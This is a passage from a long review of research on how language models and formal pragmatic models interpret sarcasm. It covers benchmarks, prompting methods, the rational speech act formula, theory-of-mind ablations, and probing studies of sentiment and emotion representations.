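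If the intended evaluation is what the speaker means to convey, the speaker's label is the correct one. But when every human observer takes a remark as sincere, a model that does the same may have made the best judgement possible from the text. One of the PragMega stories that GPT-4o got wrong with every prompt is similarly ambiguous. A teacher says of a new pupil who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The official answer is that he thinks she isn't very clever, but a teacher who distrusts exams could say the same thing and mean it.

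Jang and Frassinelli also found that generative models, the kind behind chatbots, matched speakers' labels better than observers' labels. Encoder-only models such as RoBERTa, which classify text but don't write it, matched observers' labels better. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that generative models tend to take the speaker's perspective. But the explanation may be simpler. If speakers call their remarks sarcastic more often than observers do, a model that overuses the label will agree with speakers more. Either way, a probe trained on observers' labels is trained to detect how a remark comes across, which may differ from what the speaker meant.

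### Systems that separate the readings by design

A model could score perfectly on labels that everyone accepts under any of the five hypotheses about Ann's remark. Some researchers have instead built systems that handle the literal and implied readings separately. *A Dual-Channel Framework for Sarcasm Recognition by Detecting Sentiment Conflict* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, a small neural network that predates today's chatbots. In the paper's example, "Final exam is the best gift on my birthday", the program uses a word list to pick out the sentiment words, "best gift", and passes them to a literal channel. The remaining words, roughly "final exam is on my birthday", go to an implied channel. Each channel predicts a sentiment, and a final layer uses both outputs to classify the text as sarcastic or not.

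To train the channels, the researchers needed labels for literal and implied sentiment, which the datasets didn't have. They got the literal label by counting positive and negative words, then used the same label as the implied one for sincere texts and its opposite for sarcastic texts. This method assumes that I = L × S for every text, although the formula fails for understatements and sarcastic questions.

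The network reached F1 scores of 66.4 and 82.1 on two sets of forum debates and 76.3 on tweets. A plain encoder of the type used in its channels scored 64.6, 79.7 and 71.7. The gain was largest on tweets, but learning the literal sentiment can hardly explain it, because the researchers gave the literal-sentiment objective a weight of only 0.0001 there, against 1 for the sarcasm objective. The two channels no longer helped when Zhang and colleagues used a stronger encoder, RoBERTa. That version's F1 averaged 72.1 over their six datasets, while RoBERTa alone averaged 72.5.

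A prompt can produce a similar separation without any training. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, describe one they call the chain of contradiction. It asks the model to identify a text's surface sentiment from keywords, phrases and emojis, then work out what the text really means, and finally check whether the two agree. If they don't, the model should probably answer "sarcastic". This rule would also label polite lies as sarcastic, and in the researchers' error analysis the method mislabeled sincere texts as sarcastic more often than it missed sarcasm.

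The table gives average F1 scores. The first four rows come from Yao and colleagues, who used four datasets, and the last comes from the multi-agent paper, which used three.

| Model | Plain prompt | Chain of contradiction |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 43.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0 | 71.2 |

Some individual scores changed much more than the averages did. Claude's score rose from 75.1 to 82.2 on tweets but fell from 76.6 to 73.2 on one set of forum debates.

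The improvement in GPT-4o doesn't show that understanding sarcasm takes two representations. Once GPT-4o has written that the surface sentiment is positive, those words are part of its input. It can then compare two written statements, whatever its activations contained when it first read the remark. The prompt could help a model that had lost the literal evaluation, by making it work that evaluation out again, or a model that had kept both evaluations but used them poorly. A lower score is no easier to interpret, since a model with two good representations might still write a bad first step and then reason from it.

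Yao and colleagues ran ablations on related prompts, though not on the chain of contradiction, by telling the model to ignore one kind of evidence. They didn't remove anything from its activations. One of these prompts has the model judge a text several times, using a different random set of cues each time, and takes a majority vote. With this prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average F1 fell from 70.3 to 50.3 when it was told to ignore linguistic cues such as keywords, punctuation and style, but only to 67.4 when it was told to ignore contextual cues. With another prompt, which let Claude choose which cue to consider next, ignoring linguistic cues lowered the score only from 73.0 to 72.8. The large drop therefore seems to come more from the voting procedure than from how Claude understands sarcasm, which makes it weak support for the shortcut hypothesis that models rely on surface cues.

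### Giving each reading its own agent

The multi-agent system goes further, with separate agents that all run on GPT-4.1-mini. Suppose it receives only Ann's sentence. The literal-meaning agent, which has instructions to ignore context and intention, might score "What a great start to the holiday" at 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Another agent makes up a plausible situation for the remark, and another scores how people would normally judge that situation. If the situation is a cancelled train, the score might be −0.7. The system then computes the gap between the two:

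D = 0.8 − (−0.7) = 1.5.

Another agent estimates, from 0 to 1, how well the remark fits a sarcastic intention. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines these numbers into a probability of sarcasm.

The literal score is easy to interpret, but the made-up situation is a weak point. Ann's sentence doesn't mention a train or a cancellation. An agent that generates a cancellation rather than a free upgrade has, in a sense, already treated her sentence as sarcastic. The gap D then looks like a comparison between her words and the facts, but the model made up those facts.

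The system averaged 75.0% accuracy, against 73.1% for GPT-4.1-mini with a plain prompt. The researchers trained the system's logistic regression on labelled texts and tuned its cut-off for each dataset, but the plain model had no such help. Some of the 1.9-point advantage may come from learning how each dataset uses the label. The paper reports that its ablations support the need for both the gap and the intention score, but these tests show only which numbers help the regression.

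Each language-model agent in this system writes a short rationale beside its score, so a user can read why the words sound positive and why the situation is bad. But the regression uses only the scores, so rewriting the rationales wouldn't change the verdict. An ordinary model's explanation may be more closely connected to its answer, particularly if the model writes the explanation first, but even a correct explanation of Ann's sarcasm isn't a record of how the model reached its answer. iSarcasmEval lets researchers check the content of an explanation, because the people who wrote its sarcastic texts also rewrote them without the sarcasm. A model's paraphrase could match the writer's perfectly without providing evidence for or against any of the five hypotheses.

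### Teaching the model Grice

Sato and colleagues tried a different kind of help, which was to put a summary of a linguistic theory in the prompt. One summary described Grice's theory of conversation. Another described relevance theory, Sperber and Wilson's general account of communication, in which listeners look for an interpretation that repays the effort of working it out. For comparison, the researchers asked the models for an answer alone, or for step-by-step reasoning without a theory. The percentages of irony questions that each model got right were:

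| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice | Relevance theory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 86 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 | 66 | 73 | 71 |
| phi-4 | 74 | 67 | 90 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64 | 56 | 72 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 51 | 70 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 44 | 55 | 51 |

Grice's theory helped every model. For GPT-4o, most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning itself, which raised its score from 69% to 86% without a theory. But in the labelling tests by Yao and colleagues, ordinary step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's average F1 from 67.8 to 55.7. Step-by-step reasoning can evidently help a model choose the speaker's meaning but make it worse at deciding whether a text is sarcastic.

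Reviewers wondered whether any impressive-sounding theory would raise the score, so Sato and colleagues tested invented ones. According to one, "Distance-Primacy Pragmatics", the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and the listener are standing. The researchers report these controls for all 520 of their questions, which cover metaphor, polite deception and other kinds of implied meaning as well as sarcasm. GPT-4o scored 84.2% when asked only for answers and 94.0% when given the full summary of Grice's theory. It scored 90.2% when the prompt only named Grice's theory and 90.0% when the prompt only named the distance theory. A full description of the distance theory lowered the score to 86.9%.

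The content of Grice's theory seems to matter, because no invented or irrelevant theory matched the full summary in any of the six models. Sato and colleagues say they haven't established why the summary works. It may lead the models to compare what the speaker said with what the speaker could plausibly believe. But every irony question contains an ironic remark, so a prompt that only made a model avoid the literal option would also raise its score. Testing the models on sincere versions of the same stories would show whether they had become better at recognising irony or only less likely to choose the literal option.

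## How does context decide between the two readings?

Ann's sentence is the same in both stories, so the listener has to get the difference in meaning from the situation. In *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, the Stanford psychologists Kao and Goodman (2015) give a formula for how a listener could do this. The formula describes human listeners rather than neural networks, but it shows what context has to contribute.

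### A formula for irony

Kao and Goodman's model is a rational speech act model, in which a listener works out what a speaker meant by asking why she chose those words. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who takes every sentence at face value. On hearing "The weather is amazing", this listener concludes that the weather is amazing and that the speaker feels the way people usually feel about amazing weather.

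The speaker in the model chooses her words for their effect on this literal listener. She has a topic in mind, which the paper calls the question under discussion. It may be what the weather is like, whether she is pleased or displeased, or how strongly she feels. She wants the listener to be right about that topic and doesn't mind if he is wrong about the rest. If she only wants to convey strong feeling, she can say "amazing" in a blizzard, because he will correctly conclude that she feels strongly.

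Let s be the state of the weather, A the speaker's feelings, u the sentence and q the topic. The speaker chooses a sentence with probability

Speaker(u | s, A, q) ∝ [Σ Literal(s′, A′ | u)]^λ,

where the sum covers every combination of weather and feelings that agrees with the true one on topic q. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ measures how reliably she picks the most effective sentence. (The paper writes this rule with a logarithm and an exponential, which comes to the same thing.) The real listener, who doesn't know the topic, then works backwards:

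Listener(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) × P(A | s) × Σ_q P(q) × Speaker(u | s, A, q).

P(s) is the prior, or how likely each kind of weather seemed before anyone spoke. P(A | s) is how people tend to feel about that weather, and P(q) is how likely each topic is. Looking out of the window changes only P(s).

### Ann's two stories in numbers

Suppose the start of Ann's holiday was terrible, ok or great, and she describes it with one of those words. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that a terrible start always leaves her strongly displeased, a great one strongly pleased, and an ok one indifferent. Take λ = 1 and the topic probabilities Kao and Goodman fitted to their data: 0.3 for the state of things, 0.3 for pleased or displeased, and 0.4 for strength of feeling.

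If the start was great, Ann says "great" whenever the topic is the state of things or her pleasure. When the topic is strength of feeling, "great" and "terrible" work equally well, so she says "great" half the time. Her overall probability of saying "great" is therefore 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8. If the start was terrible, "great" would mislead the literal listener on every topic except strength of feeling, so the probability is 0.4 × ½ = 0.2. If the start was ok, she never says "great".

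Now let the cancelled train make a terrible start 90% likely before she speaks, and let the upgrade do the same for a great one (these percentages are invented). Multiplying each prior by the chance that she would say "great", and rescaling, gives:

| How the holiday really started | Chance that Ann says "great" | Cancelled train: before → after she speaks | Free upgrade: before → after she speaks |
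|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terrible | 0.2 | 90% → 82% | 5% → 1% |
| Ok | 0 | 5% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Great | 0.8 | 5% → 18% | 90% → 99% |

The two stories differ only in the prior, and that difference is enough to change the reading. The sarcastic reading is more probable whenever a terrible start was more than four times as likely as a great one before Ann spoke. Her word is still slight evidence for its literal meaning, because hearing "great" lowers the chance of a terrible start from 90% to 82%. Her listener's conclusion that she is annoyed therefore comes mostly from what he already expected.

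The listener still takes Ann's choice of word into account. If she had said "ok" after the cancellation, he would have believed her, since in this example nobody with strong feelings says "ok". The irony also disappears if strength of feeling is removed from the possible topics. The chance of "great" after a terrible start then falls to zero, so the listener interprets Ann literally however many trains the railway cancels.

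### Does the formula need the literal meaning?

The model computes the literal meaning of the whole sentence as an intermediate step. Before choosing "great", the speaker has to consider how a literal listener would interpret it, and the real listener has to consider that choice to interpret the word. The literal meaning also helps in recognising irony. In Kao and Goodman's data, how ironic people found a remark correlated at 0.86 with the distance between the pleasure the model inferred and the pleasure the words literally expressed.

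A person or a language model may not need to take this step while reading. In Ann's example, the literal listener contributes only the column with 0.2, 0 and 0.8. A system that had learned those three numbers from experience could combine them with the prior and get every answer right without representing her sentence as praise. That would be direct reading, and nobody could distinguish it from a system that works through the literal listener each time by looking only at the answers.

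A rival model, *(RSA)^2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025), replaces the speaker's feelings with a variable for her rhetorical strategy, such as literal, ironic or hyperbolic. Under the ironic strategy, "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard means that the weather is terrible. The listener interprets the sentence under each strategy and averages the results, weighted by how likely each strategy is. This strategy variable is close to a sarcasm signal, which Kao and Goodman's model doesn't have. Yet on the same weather data, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues report that their model matches people's interpretations at least as well as the older kind of model does. Two models with different internal variables can thus account for much the same judgements.

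### How much the situation explains by itself

Kao and Goodman tested their model with nine pictures of weather: three sunny, three cloudy and three of rain or snow. To measure the priors, they asked 49 people how a character would rate the weather in each picture. Then 59 people saw the character look at the same view and call the weather terrible, bad, ok, good or amazing. They judged what she really thought. Each of the five sentences appeared with each picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave "The weather is terrible" an average irony rating of 0.90 with one of the sunny pictures and 0.15 with one of the rain or snow pictures.

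The researchers compared their full model with simpler ones by how well each correlated with people's judgements:

| Model | Judged weather | Judged pleasure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Words only, taken literally | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Picture only, words ignored | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Full model without strength of feeling | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Full model | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Best possible, given noise in the data | 0.90 | 0.95 |

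The full model does very well, although the researchers chose its topic probabilities and λ to fit these same judgements. The second row is troubling for research on language models because it shows that a program that never read the remark would have predicted people's judgements of the speaker's pleasure with a correlation of 0.84. Kang's story about the missed turn had the same weakness. When a language model correctly reports that Ann is annoyed, it may only be reporting how anyone would feel about a cancelled train. An experiment has to vary her words as well as her circumstances to show that the model has interpreted her remark.

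### Knowing the event, the speaker and the norms

Knowledge of the event enters the formula through P(s), and a language model may have that knowledge but give it too little weight. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the PragMega story of the teacher and the "really sharp" pupil who did badly in her exam. The model assigned a probability of 0.99 to the option that the pupil is smart.

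In real conversations the event is often missing from the text. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, draws on a corpus of Reddit comments whose writers marked their own sarcasm with "/s". Many of these comments make sense only with the picture or article that the original post linked to. To get comments that a model could understand from text alone, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* kept only examples that had at least 100 characters and a reply, which left 679 of 64,666. This crude filter must have removed many understandable comments too, but a model that fails on the rest of the corpus may do so because it doesn't know about the event, rather than because it can't understand sarcasm.

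The speaker's habits affect P(q), the probability of each topic. Suppose Ann loves to exaggerate, so that strength of feeling is her topic 80% of the time and the other two topics get 10% each. She then says "great" with probability 0.4 after a terrible start and 0.6 after a great one, so the sarcastic reading needs prior odds of only 1.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the speaker is instead her very literal uncle, whose topic is strength of feeling only 10% of the time, the odds have to exceed 19 to 1. The cancelled train gives 18 to 1, so the listener would lean very slightly towards thinking the uncle is pleased. This fits the finding by Regel and colleagues that people respond differently to irony from a habitual ironist. A writer's earlier tweets can also help programs detect sarcasm in a new one.

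Norms are harder to place in the model. P(A | s) captures part of their effect, because a listener has to know that people dislike cancelled trains. But people also use irony to remind someone of a norm they have broken, as in "Thanks for being so punctual", and Kao and Goodman say that their model leaves this out. The model has a term for what probably happened but none for what should have happened.

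### News before the remark and news after it

The formula gives the same result whether the listener hears about the train before or after Ann speaks, because it multiplies the prior by a term for the remark, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In a transformer that generates text, the order in which the context and the remark appear matters a great deal.

Such a model uses causal attention, the rule that no token draws on later ones. The rule holds at every layer, so no later word can affect the vector for "great", however many layers the model has. Compare two ways of telling the story:

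- "The railway cancelled Ann's train. Ann said, 'What a great start to the holiday.'"
- "Ann said, 'What a great start to the holiday.' The railway had cancelled her train."

When the news comes before Ann's remark, attention can carry it to every word of the remark, so the vectors there can differ between the cancellation and the upgrade. Those vectors are identical in both versions if the news comes last, because later tokens can attend to them but can't change them. Any difference between the sarcastic and the sincere reading then has to appear at the news or after it, for example while the model processes a question about Ann's mood.

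The five hypotheses therefore predict different things for the two orders:

| Hypothesis | News before the remark | News after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Both evaluations are present by the end of Ann's sentence. | The literal evaluation is on her sentence and the intended one on later tokens. |
| Replacement | Her sentence carries praise in early layers and a complaint in later ones. | The praise on her sentence stays. Only later tokens can carry a complaint in its place. |
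| Tagging | Her sentence carries the literal evaluation and a sarcasm signal. | The literal evaluation is on her sentence, and the sarcasm signal appears once the news arrives. |
| Direct reading | Her sentence carries the complaint, without any literal evaluation of the whole. | Her sentence carries at most a guess. The complaint forms after the news. |
| Shortcut | The model reacts to praise that follows a misfortune. | It reacts only if it has also learned to spot a misfortune that follows praise. |

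The guess in the direct-reading row can arise because people often use "What a great start to the holiday" sarcastically. A model that has read only those words may already lean towards sarcasm, so a probe might find a complaint on Ann's words before the model has read about the train. The upgrade version exposes such a guess, because the probe must give exactly the same reading there.

When the news comes last, strict replacement, in which the complaint overwrites the praise, cannot happen on Ann's words. If they carried praise, they still carry it when the model answers. Finding praise there doesn't show whether the model keeps the literal meaning of sarcasm, because the model processed those words before the news that reveals the sarcasm. Putting the news first is more informative, because the model could then either keep or drop the literal evaluation.

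The position of the question matters for the same reason. If the prompt opens with "Is Ann pleased?", the model can use that question when it processes her remark, and might compute only what the answer needs. If the question comes last, the model computes the vectors on her words before it reads the question, so they have to contain enough information for any question that might follow.

None of this applies to encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa, in which every token can draw on the whole text. In those models, news at the end of the story can change the vector for "great" at the beginning. Much of the older work on sarcasm detection used such models, so a finding about where they represent sarcasm may not carry over to a chatbot.

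### Same question, different context

Few tests for language models keep the words the same and change the context. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this for questions. It covers implied meaning in general rather than sarcasm, but some of its questions work as reproaches or insults. When a stern father asks his daughter, who is gaming, "Have you done your homework?", he is ordering her to stop playing. A panicked student who asks her classmates the same question is admitting that she hasn't done hers.

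Arai and Ren picked 30 everyday questions by hand, then used GPT-4o to expand them to 300 and write several contexts and implied meanings for each. Every item offers five interpretations. One is the question's ordinary meaning and the other four are what it could mean in different contexts, so a model can't find the answer by eliminating absurd options. Sixty-two people checked the items, and the researchers kept the 819 on which at least four of five annotators chose the same interpretation.

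On a subset of 400 harder items, people averaged 88%. Of the 12 models, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%. GPT-5 got 62% and the small GPT-5-nano got 45%. Guessing would give 20%. The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. The researchers chose many of the hard items because models had disagreed with the annotators on them, which lowers the models' scores. They also discarded items on which people disagreed, which raises the human average. On the full set, GPT-4o got 82%. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

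Arai and Ren found that models often gave too much weight to one detail, such as a speaker's confident tone, and chose a harsher meaning than the context supported. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but the model chose the reading "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

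Researchers usually worry about the opposite error, in which a model takes a sarcastic remark literally, as Mistral did in the teacher example. A test without sincere remarks, such as PragMega's irony questions, wouldn't catch a model that interprets every remark as hostile. The smaller models improved when told to interpret the speaker charitably, or to consider the question, the context and the speaker's intention in turn, but the larger ones hardly changed. The best of these prompts raised GPT-5-nano's score on the full set from 41% to 73%.

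Ann's minimal pair keeps the words fixed and changes the meaning, but sarcasm datasets tend not to do this. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes datasets that label the last remark in a conversation, datasets of television dialogue, and one that contrasts satirical headlines with real ones. In all of these, the sarcastic and sincere texts use different words. iSarcasmEval's literal rewordings also change the words, but keep the meaning fixed. Kao and Goodman's 45 combinations of sentence and picture come much closer to what is needed, but all are about the weather.

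### What Ann thinks her listener knows

The formula treats knowledge of the event as shared by speaker and listener. Suppose that Ann phones her mother, who hasn't heard that the train was cancelled, and says, "What a great start to the holiday." Her mother will probably believe her. If Ann knows that her mother hasn't heard, the remark looks like a lie meant to spare her the worry. If Ann thinks that her mother saw the cancellation on the news, the remark is sarcasm that her mother missed. The event, the words and Ann's annoyance are the same in both cases, so only her belief about what her mother knows separates the lie from the sarcasm.

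Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. A sarcasm detector that responds to any praise after a misfortune does not need this ability and would treat Ann's two phone calls alike. To understand sarcasm, a reader needs to keep track of what Ann believes and what she believes her mother believes.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether language models use the same internal machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatic tasks, which involve implied or indirect meaning. They first compared how 48 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, did on 22 theory-of-mind tests and 16 pragmatic ones, three of which involved irony or sarcasm. Models that did better on one kind of test tended to do better on the other, with a correlation of 0.68.

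A correlation of 0.68 accounts for slightly under half of the variation between models (0.68² ≈ 0.46), and larger models are better at most things. The researchers therefore controlled for size and type of training, and found that accuracy on theory of mind predicted pragmatic accuracy better than accuracy on two tests of general language ability did. This supports a link between theory of mind and pragmatic ability, but a third ability behind both would produce the same pattern.

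### Finding the units and switching them off

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside the models using a functional localizer, a method neuroscientists use to compare brain activity during a task that needs some ability with activity during a similar task that doesn't. In one target story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the reader has to say where Tom will look first. In a control story, a printed bus timetable is out of date, and the reader has to say what the timetable shows. Both stories involve information that has become false, but only Tom's involves a false belief.

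The researchers used four sets of such stories, covering false beliefs and desires, economic games, moral intent, and communication. GPT-5 wrote 1,400 stories from published experimental materials, 100 of each type. For each story, the researchers recorded the value of every unit in the model at the last token before the answer, where a unit is one number in the vector that a layer outputs. They then used a statistical test to select the units whose values differed reliably between target and control stories, up to 1% of all units. A stricter version required the difference to hold for every pairing of target and control types.

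They then ablated the selected units in 20 of the models by setting them to zero. As a control, they ablated the same number of units that had responded least to the difference between the stories. Averaged over all models and localizers, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic tests more than the control did. Accuracy on general language tests did not reliably drop. The researchers had also predicted that accuracy would drop more on pragmatic tests than on general language tests, but they couldn't establish this.

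The size of the effect calls for caution. For pragmatic tests, the estimated drop was 0.30 on the scale of the statistical model (these are regression coefficients, not percentage points), but only 0.07 of that was in excess of the control. About three-quarters of the damage therefore also occurred when the researchers removed units that they had chosen for their lack of response. The average also hides large differences between the sets of stories:

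| Stories used to find the units | Drop in pragmatic accuracy | Drop in excess of the control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Economic games | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| All four sets together | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Communication (irony and deception) | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral intent | 0.16 | −0.08 |

In the last three rows, the excess is too small to distinguish from zero, so the units that the researchers found with ironic stories did not matter detectably more for pragmatic tasks than the control units did. With the stricter selection, ablating these units did slightly less damage than ablating the control units. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this result puzzling.

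The design of the communication stories may explain it. In one story, Luca and Giulia are stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding, and Luca says, "Great, we'll be early." The model has to classify the remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The right answer is "ironic" or "deceitful" in every target story and "literal" or "meaningless" in every control story. Since the recording comes from the token just before the answer, the test may have picked out units that help produce one of those words. Most of the selected units were in the last layers, which fits this explanation. Such units would not necessarily help the model work out that Luca expects to be late.

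The evidence on irony itself is thin, because the ablation results combine it with metaphor, indirect speech and other pragmatic tasks and give no separate figure for it. The researchers used only those tests on which each model had beaten chance before the ablation. These included a set of irony stories for 18 of the 20 models. The researchers left out a set of sarcastic social-media posts for all 20, presumably because no model could label the posts better than chance.

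### What shared units leave open

The units may not be specific to mental states either. In 13 of the models, the researchers also tested entity tracking, where a model reads what is in each of several boxes and has to recall the contents of one. Ablating the units found with false beliefs or economic games reduced performance on this task at least as much as on theory of mind or pragmatics. To understand Ann, a model has to keep track of the fact that the railway cancelled her train and didn't upgrade her ticket. An ablation that made it lose track of such facts would lower its score on sarcasm even if the units had nothing to do with her intentions.

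If the units do represent what people believe and want, that would count against the shortcut hypothesis, at least for the tasks on which the ablation lowered performance more than the control did. It wouldn't help to choose among the other four hypotheses, because a model needs Ann's beliefs to work out her intended evaluation whether it stores the literal evaluation alongside the intended one, overwrites the literal one, tags it or never forms it.

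The kind of mistake a model makes after the ablation would be more informative than its accuracy. In the PragMega story about the children fighting in the car, the ablated model might choose the literal answer, that their father enjoys the argument, or it might answer that he is talking about the air conditioning. Both would lower accuracy equally. If the model consistently chose the literal answer, the ablation would have removed the intended evaluation and left the literal one intact. Random errors would suggest that the model could no longer follow the story.

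## How do models represent sentiment, which sarcasm usually reverses?

One of Ann's two meanings is positive and the other is negative, so a researcher who could measure sentiment in a model's activations might find both. But nearly all research on sentiment inside models has used sincere text, so it is evidence about sarcasm only by analogy.

### A direction for good and bad

The standard result dates from 2023 and comes from models that are tiny by today's standards. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 small and models from the Pythia family short reviews built from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." They recorded the vectors at the adjectives and looked for the line that best separated the positive ones from the negative ones. The simplest of their five methods subtracts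 one average from the other:

d = average positive vector − average negative vector.

All five methods found similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

To test whether the models use this direction, the researchers patched only the part of an activation that lies along it. If x is a vector from a positive review, y is the matching vector from a negative one, and d now has length 1, the patched vector is

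x + [(y − x) · d] d.

The patch gives x the sentiment value of y and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. With the most effective direction, the patch reversed the verdict of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on every template review. On phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews, it reversed 53.5% of verdicts, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

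The most effective direction came from a method that searches for whatever changes the output most, which risks fitting the quirks of the template. A direction found by simple clustering, without labels, reversed 73% of the verdicts on template text but only 15% of those on real reviews. The models clearly use information along this direction, but much of what determines their verdicts on real reviews lies outside it.

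### Sentiment gathers at commas

Models carry sentiment from emotional words to later tokens. Tigges and colleagues gave a larger Pythia model stories in which John hates parties, Mary loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to say whether John feels excited or nervous. They then swapped in activations from a version with the preferences reversed. Swapping the activations at the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and swapping only those at the commas reduced it by 37%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored John's attitude there for later use.

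The model relied more on punctuation as the distance between the preferences and the question grew. When the question came straight after the preferences, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio was 1.15.

The same thing happened in real reviews. The researchers chose Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, then removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the direction only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%.

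The full stop after "What a great start to the holiday" is therefore a promising place to look for an evaluation of the whole remark. But the stories and reviews were sincere, so these experiments don't show whether the model stores a summary of the words there or of the writer's opinion.

### What a single direction leaves out

A newer study, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that one direction captures little of the difference between a positive text and a negative one. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, told in four tones and for four audiences, which made 3,536 texts. The researchers then subtracted the activations for each bad outcome from those for the matching good one.

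In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average differences pointed in almost the same direction regardless of tone or audience, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But this shared direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference within an individual pair. Some of the remainder presumably reflects the particular event and wording, but some tracks tone. When the researchers steered Llama along the tone components, judges found the steered text closer to the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of the outputs.

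The study's four tones were formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained, so it included no sarcastic texts. But if tone can change how a model represents a good or bad outcome, sarcasm might too. Reducing Ann's remark to one number along the sentiment direction would lose any information about that change.

### Which layer and which token?

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, trained probes on every layer of three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and a set of Twitter posts labelled with six emotions. They concluded that sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers and emotion in the early ones.

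Their best results for the 8-billion-parameter model show a less clear pattern. On one set of reviews, a probe that combined the vectors of all the tokens scored 96.1% at layer 3 and 96.0% at layer 14. For the Twitter emotions, the best probe used layer 0, the first layer, and scored 86.9%, while the best probe on the last token alone scored 68.9%. Little information from different words has been combined at layer 0, so the probe is probably detecting emotional vocabulary. That works well on sincere text, but on Ann's sentence the probe would detect "great" and probably label the sentence positive.

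When asked directly about the same reviews, without examples, the smallest model was right 72.1% of the time, while a probe on its activations reached 94.5%. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled reviews, but it shows that the activations did contain the information.

Probe results also depend on the prompt. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, probed the last token in Llama and Gemma models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the same collection of Twitter posts, accuracy never rose above 57% when the prompt contained only the post, but it reached 81% in the later layers when the prompt also told the model to identify the emotion. A longer instruction with the same intent brought accuracy back down to 58% at best, so the exact wording seems to matter as much as the request. The 81%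 result alone therefore doesn't establish the tagging hypothesis's claim that the model computes the emotion only on request.

Maheswaran and Desarkar think such differences in prompts and datasets explain why earlier studies disagreed about which layers represent emotion. They also found that emotion vectors from one dataset could sort pairs of texts from another with little loss of accuracy. The representation therefore seems fairly general, even if the layer where a probe finds it depends on the prompt and dataset.

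### Whose emotion does Claude represent?

For sarcasm it matters who has the feeling, and *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, addresses that question. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's own model, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The main axis along which the 171 vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, so it is closely related to the sentiment direction.

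The researchers tested the vectors' influence by asking Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, while steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

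Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors partly follow the emotion named in the text, partly the emotion of whoever is speaking, and partly the emotion of what comes next. Early layers mostly reflect the emotional meaning of the words. Later layers take in the context and represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. In a chat, the values at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply, correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 for the values at the end of the user's message.

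The model also represents the emotion of the person now speaking separately from that of the other person in the conversation, along nearly perpendicular directions. The same arrangement appeared in dialogues between two invented characters, so these directions are not specific to the user or to Claude. When a text said that one person was calm and another was not, a later "her" referring to the calm person reactivated the "calm" vector in the later layers. The researchers found no activity that continuously tracked one character's mood. Claude seems to retrieve the emotion when the text makes it relevant.

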